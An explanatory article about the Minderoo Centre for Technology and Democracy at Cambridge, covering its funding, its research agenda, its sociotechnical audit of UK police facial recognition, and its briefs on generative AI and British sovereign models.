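# The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy: its research agenda on AI accountability and democratic oversight

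## What the centre is and how it expects research to shift power

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. It studies the power that technology companies hold over citizens, workers and the natural environment, and the power that public bodies gain when they use those companies' systems. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, provided the founding grant and the name. The centre formally opened in September 2021 under the sociologist Gina Neff, who still directs it. It publishes academic papers, policy reports and written evidence to parliaments and regulators.

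The centre was first based at CRASSH, the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. Work began about a year before the formal launch. CRASSH (2020) was already hosting the centre that August and called it the first node of a planned international network. John Naughton, the co-founder who chairs the advisory board, is a systems engineer by background and the technology columnist of *The Observer*. According to the centre's profile *Professor John Naughton*, he had earlier run a two-year CRASSH project on technology and democracy with David Runciman, a professor of politics. Neff came from the Oxford Internet Institute and is now also a professor at Queen Mary University of London. She led the team behind the *A to Z of AI*, an educational website that was part of Google's AI skills training, according to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's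 *Professor Gina Neff*.

The planned network became the Tech Impact Network, a group of university centres with money from Minderoo. Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'*, a reprint of the 2020 announcement, puts the initial grants at 20 million Australian dollars, for centres at Cambridge, Oxford, Western Australia, New York University and the University of California, Los Angeles. According to the University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*, the network had five years to tackle "lawlessness" in the technology industry. The Cambridge centre, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, describes itself in its *Annual report 2021-2022* as the first of the network and counts only eight core staff. By March 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024), it had ten, plus thirty affiliated researchers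 elsewhere.

Four themes organised the centre's early work: public understanding of digital technology, the future of work, the environmental impact of digital systems, and trust between society and the companies that run those systems. An early programme description, the University of Cambridge's *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH*, included a fifth theme, which was to find and foster creative uses of technology that could revive constitutional democracy, like those that had appeared in Europe over the previous decade. The later list of four omits this aim, which tilts the agenda towards restraining harmful technology and away from building democratic technology, although individual researchers kept working on alternatives.

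Accountability, one of three terms that recur in the centre's work, is a relation in which someone who holds power must explain its use to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. An explanation alone is not enough. Microsoft, Google and Amazon acknowledge in their corporate reports that investment in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is making them miss their carbon targets. If no public body can then demand that they change course, the companies have disclosed the problem without becoming accountable for it.

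Democratic oversight is scrutiny and control of technology by citizens and by the bodies that answer to them, such as parliaments, regulators and courts. For example, a local council exercises it when it can hear residents' views on a proposed data centre and then refuse permission. A sociotechnical approach considers a technology together with the people, rules and institutions involved in its use. If police use a camera to compare passing faces with a list of wanted people, a technical test measures how often the software matches correctly. A sociotechnical assessment also examines who put the faces on the list, what officers do after an alert and which law permits any of it. The centre later based an audit of police forces on those questions.

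### The chain from research to change

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organisation expects its work to produce the result it wants. The centre's theory is reconstructed here from statements made over several years, not taken from a formal plan, and it rests on four premises.

The centre starts from the claim, made on *What we do*, an earlier page of its website, that technology companies' "uncontrolled accumulation of power" threatens both democracy and the planet. Its researchers gave examples in *Can we trust the organisations creating our digital information infrastructure?* (2021), including a *Washington Post* report that Facebook knew its race-blind handling of hate speech hurt minorities and did too little about it, and an *MIT Technology Review* investigation that found large platforms had paid millions of dollars to clickbait operators. The environmental part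 of the claim is mainly about data centres, which use energy and land while nearby communities often have no say in the decision.

Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, gives the argument its fullest form. The essay grew out of a talk at Columbia University in the week of Donald Trump's re-election in November 2024. By democracy Neff means an order in which decisions are accountable and transparent to the public, and she extends it, following the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, to a voice for people at work. She then brings four charges against AI as companies now build and sell it:

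- It centralises control. Two US companies hold 55 per cent of the world's cloud computing capacity, she writes (she cites no source for the figure), and they have turned an early lead in data into ownership of infrastructure that others must rent.
- It feeds an ideology of growth, in which anyone who proposes regulation looks like an enemy of the economy.
- Its promoters put efficiency before accountability.
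- It joins control to unaccountable power, because companies plan data centres, electricity supply and undersea cables largely out of public view.

Neff is less clear about where these tendencies come from. In the abstract she calls them "inherent" to AI, yet she ends by insisting that alternatives exist and that the outcome depends on people's choices. If centralisation is inherent to AI, oversight can do little beyond limiting where people use it. If it comes from who owns the computers and on what terms, then competition law, disclosure rules and public investment could change it. Nearly all her evidence points to the second explanation: Amazon's pursuit of market control since the 1990s, the concentration of capital, and governments' reluctance to regulate. She also concedes that historians largely discount the best-known example in this tradition, the philosopher Langdon Winner's story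 that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges to keep Black New Yorkers from a beach. Her shorter version for the university, *Whether democracy can survive AI will depend on us*, ties the anti-democratic tendencies to AI "as it exists now", and the centre's programme makes most sense on that reading.

The next premise is that citizens of modern states depend on technologies that most people, in the words of *What we do*, "have neither the interest nor expertise to understand". The early programme description used a blunter phrase, "countering public ignorance". People who don't know how a platform makes money or what a data centre consumes are badly placed to demand anything of either.

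Independent research is supposed to fill that gap. Companies know most about their own systems, but they have an interest in what others learn. Neff argues, for example, that at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, companies presented themselves as the only true experts and suggested that governments could never manage the dangers. The foundation had a similar worry about universities. When it launched the network, its research chair, Fiona David, said that work on the ethics of technology suffered from "a massive problem of industry capture", meaning that the industry had gained too much sway over its critics.

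Finally, somebody has to act on the findings. The centre said in *Do digital technologies always provide the right solutions to society's questions?* (2021) that its research would raise society's capacity to question technology platforms, including their business models and lobbying, and that it would connect this research to journalists, advocates and policymakers "who are trying to make change". The original plan also proposed building up reporting skills with the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and *Observer*, and *The Economist*. Neff went further than supplying evidence when she said in the announcement of her post, *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021), that the centre would "campaign for fundamental change globally".

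### Can evidence do the work?

The last step matters most and has the least support, and Neff's own essay describes a case that is difficult for it. Under President Biden, the sociologist Alondra Nelson led White House work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which asked companies to make their systems safe and fair, to tell people when a system was making decisions about them, and to let them opt out. An executive order followed. This work brought critical scholarship on technology into government, about as close to power as research gets. Yet Neff concludes that these measures could not check the companies' market power and set no binding rules. In January 2025 she expected the incoming administration to gut the approach altogether.

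Nearly two years later, Hendrix and Tucker (2026), in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, opened a series of events in Washington policy circles with the same puzzle, asking why so many years of talk about technology had not produced laws that keep companies in check. A shortage of findings does not explain this well, because companies with money and access can win a vote even after losing the argument about the evidence, if their opponents have neither.

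Other organisations with similar aims have drawn that conclusion. The American research institute Data & Society, in *Our 2025–2029 Strategy*, lists building "collective power" as one of its means of change. The Minderoo Foundation, which funds the Cambridge centre, has used a more commercial kind of leverage. Its *Frontier Technology* (2022) reports that the foundation pressed companies through shareholder resolutions, supported technology workers and helped small Australian publishers bargain jointly with Google. A company can ignore a report more easily than a shareholder vote or suppliers negotiating together.

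Research can still be useful, and the centre's 2021 wording allows for this problem by referring to people who are already trying to make change. On this modest view, evidence strengthens efforts that others have begun. The centre's early work on online safety fits this view, since a parliamentary committee was already examining a draft law and approached the centre for help. But the modest view cannot support the larger promise to "reset the relationship between technology and democracy". To support that promise, the centre would need to explain where political pressure comes from when no committee is asking for help.

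The centre's first annual report counted more than 21,000 website views and 1,000 attendances at events. Two years later the totals were 49,000 and over 4,000. These figures show that more people encountered the work, which is necessary for the later steps in the chain, but they are not evidence that a regulator or company behaved differently.

There is also a democratic objection that if most people have neither the expertise nor the interest to follow these systems, better reports will mostly reach officials, journalists and campaigners. Experts would be speaking to other professionals on the public's behalf. In the 2024 annual report, Neff wrote of getting "the right voices to the tables" where decisions happen, and a sceptic may ask who chooses those voices. But the same report commits the centre to meaningful participation by people affected by automated systems.

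Julia Rone, one of the centre's first researchers, warned in *Meet the team* (2021) that more state regulation raises the question of "how to regulate the regulators". She wanted control to be spread widely, with parliaments legislating while the media, trade unions, social movements and courts watch, obstruct and judge. She proposed to study this through disputes over data centres, whose owners' global climate promises can conflict with local energy needs. In this account, citizens are parties with their own interests, who often lack a say in decisions more than they lack an explanation.

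Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a related criticism of the whole field. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that scholarship on AI and democracy rests on strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works, which steer researchers towards the wrong questions. Farrell's summary, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, adds that many people in AI would like a democracy without politics. The criticism largely doesn't apply to Rone's work, but it does apply to the language of public ignorance. That language treats disagreement about technology as something that information can cure, but a warehouse worker and a warehouse owner may understand a monitoring system equally well and still want opposite things from it.

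Neff's later writing moves away from that language. In the university piece, she looks for hope in what ordinary people already do with AI. They adopt it, campaign against facial recognition in public places, demand openness about hiring algorithms, or adapt tools to direct council money to neglected groups. If she is right, some of the knowledge the centre wants to supply already exists, and research can help by recording it and bringing it to people with authority.

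### Whose independence, and from whom?

The centre calls itself independent. Its claim to independence from the technology industry is strong, because its founding money came from a philanthropy that set out to escape that industry's influence. Its independence from the donor is less clear. Andrew and Nicola Forrest, whose fortune comes from mining, founded Minderoo in Perth in 2001, and Business News' *Minderoo maps a path with 2030 vision* puts the foundation's assets at 8.2 billion Australian dollars. In 2022 the foundation said its technology mission was to "dismantle the power imbalance between big tech and society", which is close to the centre's own purpose. Andrew Forrest spoke of the "harmful and abusive impact" of technology on people when he welcomed Neff's appointment, and a donor with that view was unlikely to fund a centre that doubted it.

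Foundation staff have also sat on the centre's advisory board. Sarah Wynn-Williams, who ran Minderoo's technology programme, was a member in 2021–22, and Emma McDonald, acting head of the foundation's "impact missions", was one in 2024. The other members included academics and journalists, and Naughton was the chair. By 2024 the centre also had project funding from British research councils, the European Union's Horizon Europe programme and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It hired one full-time researcher for the Horizon Europe work and another for the Red Cross work. Project grants end with their projects, however, and general support on the scale of Minderoo's is harder to replace.

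The foundation now also campaigns on AI policy itself. It launched the SafeAI campaign in Australia in 2025 and, in May 2026, brought experts together with the deputy prime minister and other ministers at Parliament House in Canberra. The foundation's *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026) lists seven priorities from that discussion. Several would suit the Cambridge centre, including a legal duty of care for digital platforms and stronger privacy law. Another, a strategy to attract data centres to Australia, fits less well with Cambridge research on the harm data centres do to the places around them. Nobody from the centre is on the attendance list. The foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* also describes a three-year project, begun in 2025 with unnamed British partners, to advance regulatory reform and align it with Australia's.

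No available evidence shows Minderoo directing the centre's research, suppressing a result or altering a recommendation. The better-grounded concern is that a funder can shape a field by choosing whom to support, even if it never interferes afterwards. A centre that needs its next grant from the same source also has a reason to avoid subjects that would embarrass the funder.

On 20 July 2026 the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (2026), a university institute that works with business leaders and policymakers, announced that the centre was joining it, with a new three-year gift of £3 million from Minderoo. The stated purpose was to "help businesses navigate the AI transition". The money would also support research to inform policymaking and strengthen democratic institutions, but the announcement does not warn about the power of technology companies.

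The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's website still describes the uncontrolled accumulation of power by technology companies as a major threat to democracy and the environment, and lists rebalancing power among the centre's aims. The language around that warning has softened. An earlier page, *Who are we*, described the researchers as "radical re-thinkers" of power relationships, whereas the site now says they address "the most pressing challenges" in governing technology. In *AI & Technology*, the centre's new host institute says that weak governance frameworks, misaligned incentives and limited organisational capability are holding back responsible use of AI. On this account firms need help to do better, whereas the centre was founded on the view that some firms have too much power and need to be stopped.

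Neff defended the move on practical grounds, saying the institute offers "another avenue for us to translate research into impact". Lindsay Hooper, the institute's chief executive, pointed to its global business networks and its experience in driving change. These networks address a weakness in the centre's theory of change, because companies that buy AI can refuse a contract or insist on terms, which a research team cannot. A bank or a hospital supplier that depends on two or three cloud providers may also share the centre's worry about concentration. But in 2025 Neff had warned against stories that present AI as an engine of growth to which everyone must adapt, and "navigating the transition" is close to such a story. How useful the networks are to the centre depends largely on whether the businesses are mainly customers of the large technology companies or include those companies themselves,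 and the announcement does not identify them.

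## Auditing police use of facial recognition

The centre's most detailed work on accountability concerns police forces rather than technology companies. In October 2022 it published a sociotechnical audit, which checks police use of facial recognition against legal, ethical and technical standards. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a computer science graduate, developed the audit under Neff's supervision during a year as a visiting fellow on a Rotary Foundation scholarship. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit and Neff, 2023) then presented the method at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

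The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) covers three ways of identifying people, according to the web page for the original report. Live facial recognition checks passing faces against a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Retrospective facial recognition does this later, with stored images such as stills from security cameras. An officer can also use a mobile phone app to photograph someone in the street and check the picture against the watchlist on the spot.

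### What kind of audit it is

Testers measure the accuracy of facial recognition software by running it on faces whose identities they know and counting the mistakes. In *Making Algorithms Public*, Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) explain the limits of this approach with a remark by the statisticians Gelman and Nolan that it is hard to make a biased coin, and an unfair toss usually comes from how someone throws it. An auditor who examines only the coin will miss an unfair throw, and one who examines both still hasn't asked whether a coin toss is a fair way to decide the matter. In policing, the coin is the software and the throw is how the force uses it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that even unbiased software can affect marginalised communities unequally, depending on where and how much police use it.

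Police forces also review their own compliance with the law, for instance through impact assessments. At the launch event, transcribed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), Radiya-Dixit said that such assessments are often broad, often cover only the law and are usually written for the police themselves. She designed her audit for regulators, policymakers and civil society groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that independent audits tend to be better than internal ones, but that outside auditors have serious trouble getting the data they need.

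Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) use the term "sociotechnical audit" for a different method. *Sociotechnical Audits* studies how an algorithm and its users affect each other over time. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the researchers built a browser-based tool, Intervenr, and used it to test the advertising industry's claim that targeted adverts work better. Their audit is an experiment with users, whereas Radiya-Dixit's assesses an institution, and most of the people whose faces the cameras scan never use the system.

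### From standards to a scorecard

Radiya-Dixit began by collecting existing standards. She took them from the Human Rights Act, the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act, from court decisions, from recommendations by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, the British data protection regulator) and from academic literature. More than thirty people in universities, government, civil society and police organisations gave feedback. She then turned the standards into a scorecard with four groups of questions:

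- Legal compliance: how the police show that they meet the three acts, for example with an adequate human rights assessment.
- Reliability: how accurate the software is, whether it performs worse for some groups, and whether the police use it with sound procedures.
- Police decisions: how officers review a match, what training they have, and who answers for it when someone comes to harm.
- Expertise and oversight: whether an independent ethics committee, civil society and the wider community can scrutinise the deployment.

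An auditor scores each question on the available evidence. The centre calls the standards "minimum" ones, which suggests that a good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. But its press release and launch talk don't include an overall pass mark or a weight for each question, so the individual findings are more informative than the verdict that a deployment "failed".

A police force that tests its software for bias but does not publish the results fails any standard that requires openness, whatever the results were. This follows from the centre's idea of accountability, since outsiders cannot judge an explanation they never receive. But a failure may then mean either that there is evidence of harm or that evidence is missing, and readers need to know which.

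A force that fails to meet the standards has not necessarily broken the law. Neff told Tech Monitor that the standards were a benchmark drawn from guidelines and existing law, not legal requirements in themselves. Some coverage lost this distinction. JURIST's *Cambridge report finds UK police use of facial recognition technology may breach* (2022) has "may" in its headline, but its opening sentence describes the report as claiming that police had breached human rights obligations. The centre itself wrote that the deployments "may have infringed upon privacy rights".

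### Three deployments, and the Bridges ruling

Radiya-Dixit applied the scorecard to two deployments by South Wales Police and one by London's Metropolitan Police, and all three failed. The centre found the same broad faults in each: doubtful compliance with privacy law, no transparent evaluation of discrimination, no reliable human check on the software's matches, no clear redress for people harmed, and no regular independent oversight.

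In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully in its trial from 2017 to 2019, as Computer Weekly recounts. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had brought the case. The judges held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to deploy the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law". They also held that the force had breached its duty under equality law by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. They did not hold that live facial recognition is unlawful in itself.

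The audit's standards come partly from court decisions, so a deployment that the Court of Appeal had already ruled against was almost certain to fail. Its failure is a reasonable check on the scorecard but adds little to the case against the police. The ethical findings add more, because they show that South Wales Police had used the cameras at a peaceful protest and had not consulted the public or civil society before the trials. The force's ethics body included no independent expert in human rights or data protection, according to the passage of the report quoted in Biometric Update's *‘Minimum ethical and legal standards’ urged for UK facial recognition*.

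The force's mobile phone trial, from December 2021 to March 2022, is a better test of whether it had learned from the ruling. Officers needed a reason to stop someone before taking a photograph, so the app was less indiscriminate than a camera scanning a crowd. The watchlist was still a problem. ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* reports the audit's finding that the watchlist had no clear limit on how serious an offence had to be for someone to be included. The watchlist also contained unlawfully retained custody pictures of people who had been arrested but not convicted.

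The Metropolitan Police made ten trial deployments of facial recognition between August 2016 and February 2019. *Face Recognition* (2024) gives figures for one of them, at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford, east London, on 28 June 2018. In six hours the system checked about 10,000 faces against a watchlist of 486 people and produced five alerts, each of which went to a trained officer for review.

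The auditor has to decide whether such scanning was "necessary in a democratic society", the test for interfering with privacy under the Human Rights Act. The audit found that it may not have been. Two academics, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, had earlier reviewed the trial independently. Statewatch's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* summarises their review as finding the trial unlawful, although only a court could decide whether it was.

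The Met evaluated its software for bias but did not publish the results. It published some demographic data, but according to the report it did not record the ethnicity or sex of the people its officers spoke to, searched or arrested after an alert, so nobody outside the force could tell whether the trial had led to racial profiling. Radiya-Dixit also found no robust remedy for people the system harmed. She noted that the force had used the cameras at a Black Caribbean festival in 2017, where officers stopped many innocent people after false matches.

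Public debate about the trial has mostly been about accuracy, and the figures quoted differ widely. Engadget's *UK police fail to use facial recognition ethically and legally, study finds* reports that the Met put false alerts with its latest software below 0.08 per cent and claimed a 70 per cent success rate for the period up to 2020, while an expert from the University of Essex put the success rate at 19 per cent. A system can have both a very low rate of false alerts and a low success rate. At 0.08 per cent, a crowd of 10,000 produces eight false alerts. If the system also correctly identifies two people on the watchlist, only two of its ten alerts are right. The false alert rate measures the risk to any one passer-by, but an officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs to know how often alerts are wrong.

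### The police replies and a later accuracy test

The Met told ITPro that it would have welcomed a chance to speak to the researchers and show them its latest data and legal framework. It said it had run the trials to learn before launching live facial recognition in January 2020 with published documents on law, data and equality. The complaint about timing is fair, because the Met's trials had ended more than three years before the report came out. Neff told Tech Monitor that all current police uses had failed, but an audit of three finished trials cannot support that claim. At the report's launch, Fraser Sampson, then the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said that police were still facing statistics four or five years old. He added that removing bias from an algorithm does not stop people from using it in a biased way.

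The Met argued that the Court of Appeal had recognised the police's common law powers as a basis for using facial recognition, within a framework that contains safeguards. But the court also found South Wales Police's safeguards inadequate, so a force can rely on the ruling only to the extent that its own safeguards are stronger. South Wales Police was more conciliatory. Its assistant chief constable, Mark Travis, said that the legal challenge had enabled the force to make its use of the technology "responsible, proportionate and fair".

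In April 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, published an accuracy test of NEC's NeoFace V4 software. Dadge's *Facial recognition policing* notes that both forces use this software. It scores each comparison between a face and a watchlist picture, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that the police choose. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people the police want.

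The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy summarised the results in *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023). At a threshold of 0.6 or above, the system had a very low rate of false matches and no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex. Below 0.6, differences between groups appeared. The Met had run its ten trial deployments at 0.55. Based on the laboratory's findings, the software would have performed worse for Black people than for white people at that setting.

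The test gave the Met independent evidence that its software treats groups alike at the right setting, and the centre welcomed the improvement. But it also showed why the unpublished evaluation mattered, because outsiders could not have known in 2018 that the chosen threshold disadvantaged some racial groups. The centre also observed that the test came only after many deployments.

### Does a failed audit justify a ban?

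The report also recommended a ban on police use of facial recognition in publicly accessible places. The Minderoo Centre's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022) supports the ban on the grounds that existing law does not protect people well enough and that the deployments fell short of minimum standards. These reasons do not justify a ban by themselves, because both problems could be fixed. Parliament could pass a stronger law, and a force could publish its bias tests, put a human rights expert on its ethics committee and give people a way to complain and obtain a remedy.

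A ban would follow if no realistic use of facial recognition could ever meet the audit's standards. When someone at the launch asked for an example that would pass, Radiya-Dixit saw "a potential" for one but doubted that current practice came close. Sampson replied that some use had to be able to pass, or the audit would be a list of ideals that its makers knew were unattainable. Radiya-Dixit's answer leaves that possibility open, so the audit doesn't establish that every realistic use would fail.

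Mass scanning might be wrong however well the police govern it. Nour Haider, a lawyer at the campaign group Privacy International, compared it at the launch to stopping and searching people continuously. She feared that people who could not protest anonymously would stay at home. She would have allowed the police only non-live checks that compare one face with one picture, for example inside a police station. This is a serious argument for a ban, but it does not depend on the audit, because it would hold even if every force had a perfect score. Haider also warned that British approval would help sell the technology to countries without the same safeguards.

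Neff told Tech Monitor that the technology's risks were "far greater than any small benefit". Figures from the time gave this view some support. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition in surveillance keeps growing but so do doubts*, the Met scanned roughly 125,000 faces between February 2020 and July 2022 and made nine arrests. But the findings the centre publicised concern risks and safeguards and don't estimate the technology's benefits. An argument for a ban that depends on those benefits being small would also weaken if they grew.

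The same failures make a stronger case for a moratorium, which would halt use until certain conditions are met. Responding to the audit, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a comprehensive law on biometric technologies and a regulator to enforce it. She wanted systems that compare one face with many kept out of public spaces until Parliament passed such a law. A moratorium addresses the centre's complaint about a gap in the law without assuming that the gap can't be filled. The police record also supports halting use first, since the Met deployed the technology before independent testing and South Wales Police tightened its rules after losing in court.

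Campaigners who want a permanent ban take a risk when they rely on a test that police can learn to pass. Geiger and colleagues give the example of Gender Shades, a 2018 audit that found commercial face-analysis software much less accurate for darker-skinned women. A follow-up two years later found no significant differences in the same systems, but critics of police surveillance still objected because they opposed the surveillance itself. The centre's scorecard is much broader, but a force that passes it could still use the result to argue against a ban.

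### Police use and the law in 2026

Police use of facial recognition has grown since the report. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. The government has also put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* lists both live cameras and photographs taken by officers as typical uses.

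These figures make it harder to call the benefit small, though arrests alone do not measure how much crime the cameras prevented. The Met reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year. The Home Office gives no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, so the fall may have other causes.

The ICO has begun its own audits of police forces. In *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT*, Keaney (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner, introduced the first, of South Wales Police and Gwent Police. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*, the ICO agreed the audit's scope with both forces in advance and was "encouraged" by what it found. The audit covered necessity, proportionality, fairness and accuracy under data protection law, a narrower range than Radiya-Dixit's. The ICO said the forces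 could show a lawful source for their watchlist pictures, but it did not answer when Computer Weekly asked how they keep out the millions of unlawfully held custody images in the national police database. Radiya-Dixit had found a version of this problem in the South Wales watchlist.

No single statute yet governs police facial recognition in England and Wales. Forces rely on their common law powers, within limits set by human rights, data protection and equality law and by the Bridges ruling. The Home Office calls the present rules a "vast patchwork". After a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026, it promised a specific law in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). Police would have to show that their use was proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people might be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the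 technology for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, who now holds Sampson's former post as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but said much was still undecided, including how the law would measure necessity and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had also seen differences in practice between forces. By 17 November the government had not yet laid the necessary Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

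Much of this resembles what the audit asked for, but that is weak evidence that the audit influenced it. Neither the Home Office's announcement nor Webster's statement mentions the audit. The Court of Appeal had criticised the rules on watchlists and the lack of bias checks two years before the report appeared in 2022, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had called for new legislation in June of that year. The clearest uptake is among researchers. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, cites the audit as an example of third-party auditing, and Geiger and colleagues cite the conference paper. The government has not adopted the ban and is instead paying for more cameras. Its announcement also offers no new remedy for people police stop because of a false match, although the lack of redress was one of the audit's main findings.

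## Holding technology companies to account, and the turn to generative AI after 2022

Companies that collect personal data often rely on the customer's agreement, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's work on consumer data examined how they get it. Ann Kristin Glenster, the centre's senior policy adviser on technology law, studied deceptive design, meaning websites and apps that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. One example is a bright button for accepting all tracking next to a faint link for refusing it. A click is poor evidence of agreement if the design tricked the person into making it. Glenster reported on a workshop on the subject at the Nobel Prize Summit, and the centre then sent evidence to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, urging regulators to look again at how companies extract personal data to profile people for profit.

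Stefanie Felsberger joined the centre after a PhD on how people use period-tracking apps, which hold some of consumers' most intimate data. At the centre she worked on AI4TRUST, a European project in which 17 organisations are building AI tools to help fact-checkers counter misinformation. By then the centre was spending more of its time on AI.

In March 2024 the annual report named three areas for future work. The centre would press for responsible AI and for a say for the people it affects, support a healthy digital public sphere, and try to stop digital infrastructure from undermining climate goals. By December 2026 the website of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy listed three projects:

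- "Rights, responsibilities and accountability" is about helping people to live well and take part in democracy as AI spreads through daily life.
- "Fair and sustainable societal transitions" covers the effects of emerging technologies on work, economies and the planet.
- "Protecting democracy and strengthening governance" covers the rule of law, corporate governance and political processes.

Most of these concerns predate the AI boom. Work, trust and the environment were founding themes, though climate no longer has its own heading. The new questions were who should build generative AI and whether companies may train it on other people's work without paying. The choice of partners has also changed. In 2024 the centre wrote of working with "communities and researchers", while the description of the project on transitions now lists "business, civil society, and policymakers" as intended collaborators.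 One-line descriptions are weak evidence of what researchers do, but these are consistent with the centre's 2026 move to an institute that works with companies.

### Should Britain build its own models?

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of such material. The centre's main policy statement on the technology is the brief *Generative AI*, published in October 2023 with the Bennett Institute for Public Policy and ai@cam, the university's AI programme. Glenster and Gilbert (2023) compared the technology's importance to that of the web and asked how it could make Britain more productive.

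Glenster and Gilbert's answer depends on the difference between foundation models, which are large and general-purpose, and the applications that developers build on them. Harvey AI, for example, sells lawyers research and drafting tools that run on OpenAI's models. Glenster and Gilbert wanted Britain to lead in applications and advised against spending public money on new foundation models to compete with OpenAI and Google.

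Glenster and Gilbert saw cost as the main reason for Britain not to compete in building generative AI models. Training a single model takes thousands of specialised chips, at about $10,000 each. Britain had little computing capacity and no technology giant to pay for more, and its venture capital market was worth $31 billion in 2022, compared with $235 billion in the United States. They also doubted that success would be worth much. Most developers had trained their models on the same openly available data, which made a lasting lead hard to defend, and Meta had released a powerful model, Llama 2, that other firms could use commercially. They expected larger gains to come from changing how ordinary firms produce things, as assembly lines once did. They proposed tax credits for firms that adopt generative AI, prizes for good uses that employees discover, and new school and university courses.

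Later figures support them on cost. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) puts the cost of training an advanced foundation model above £1 billion. The government has promised its Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, at most half that amount.

It is less clear that a centre opposed to concentrated power should want a country to rent its models from a few foreign companies. Glenster and Gilbert's forecasts conflict about how competitive the market will be. When they argue against building models, they suggest that competition may push prices down until one model is much like another. Earlier in the brief, they say a few dominant providers will probably emerge and then raise prices. Renting is fairly safe in a competitive market, because an application developer can switch to a cheaper supplier. If a few companies dominate, they can set the terms for every British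 business that depends on them. In an appendix, they warn that the market "may tend towards monopoly" and further entrench Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, but they list this among subjects that the brief is too narrow to explore, even though it was the most important of those subjects for this centre.

The Bennett School of Public Policy and the Minderoo centre were ai@cam's partners on the sovereignty brief of November 2025 (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025). According to the brief, public services turn by default to established technology companies, so public spending deepens the dependence that the government's AI strategy should reduce. A foreign supplier of diagnostic software to the National Health Service (NHS) could restrict or alter the software without warning. The government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Nvidia are not binding and give the public few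 means of oversight.

In 2023 Glenster and Gilbert recommended that the government lobby the big cloud companies to put computing clusters in Britain, so that bodies like the NHS could use AI without sending sensitive data abroad. That has since come closer to happening. In September 2025 Microsoft announced £22 billion of investment in infrastructure, and Google committed £5 billion to AI research and infrastructure. More data can now stay in the country, but American companies will own the machines. ai@cam considers it debatable how much control local storage brings, given the powers US law provides.

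Reliance on foreign models therefore deepens the concentration of power unless the government attaches conditions. A subsidised national model would be expensive and might only add one more powerful company, so it is not an obvious cure. ai@cam accepts that Britain cannot be self-sufficient. It wants the government to be a major customer for British AI, to use competition policy against lock-in, and to insist that foreign partners share knowledge. Glenster and Gilbert had mentioned tougher measures, including a preference for British suppliers and challenges to foreign takeovers, as part of a possible strategy they called "AI Nationalism", but they did not endorse it. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes a national laboratory for open-source AI, which would build reusable components and make it easier to change suppliers.

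Dependence can also reach the people who advise the government. Matt Clifford, the public face of the sovereign AI strategy, joined Anthropic in September 2026. *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026), a hostile commentary in openDemocracy, complains that British start-ups must now compete for public contracts against the man who was supposed to champion them.

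### A law to earn trust

Glenster and Gilbert also wanted an AI bill. The Conservative government of the time had set out five principles, including fairness and accountability, and expected existing regulators to apply them. The principles were not binding, and Glenster and Gilbert called them "so vague as to be nearly vacuous". Their bill would write an ethical framework into law across several sectors and ban high-risk uses, for example in critical infrastructure. Legislation could also specify who must test a system when a British firm builds on another company's model. A central AI office would make sure regulators enforced the rules.

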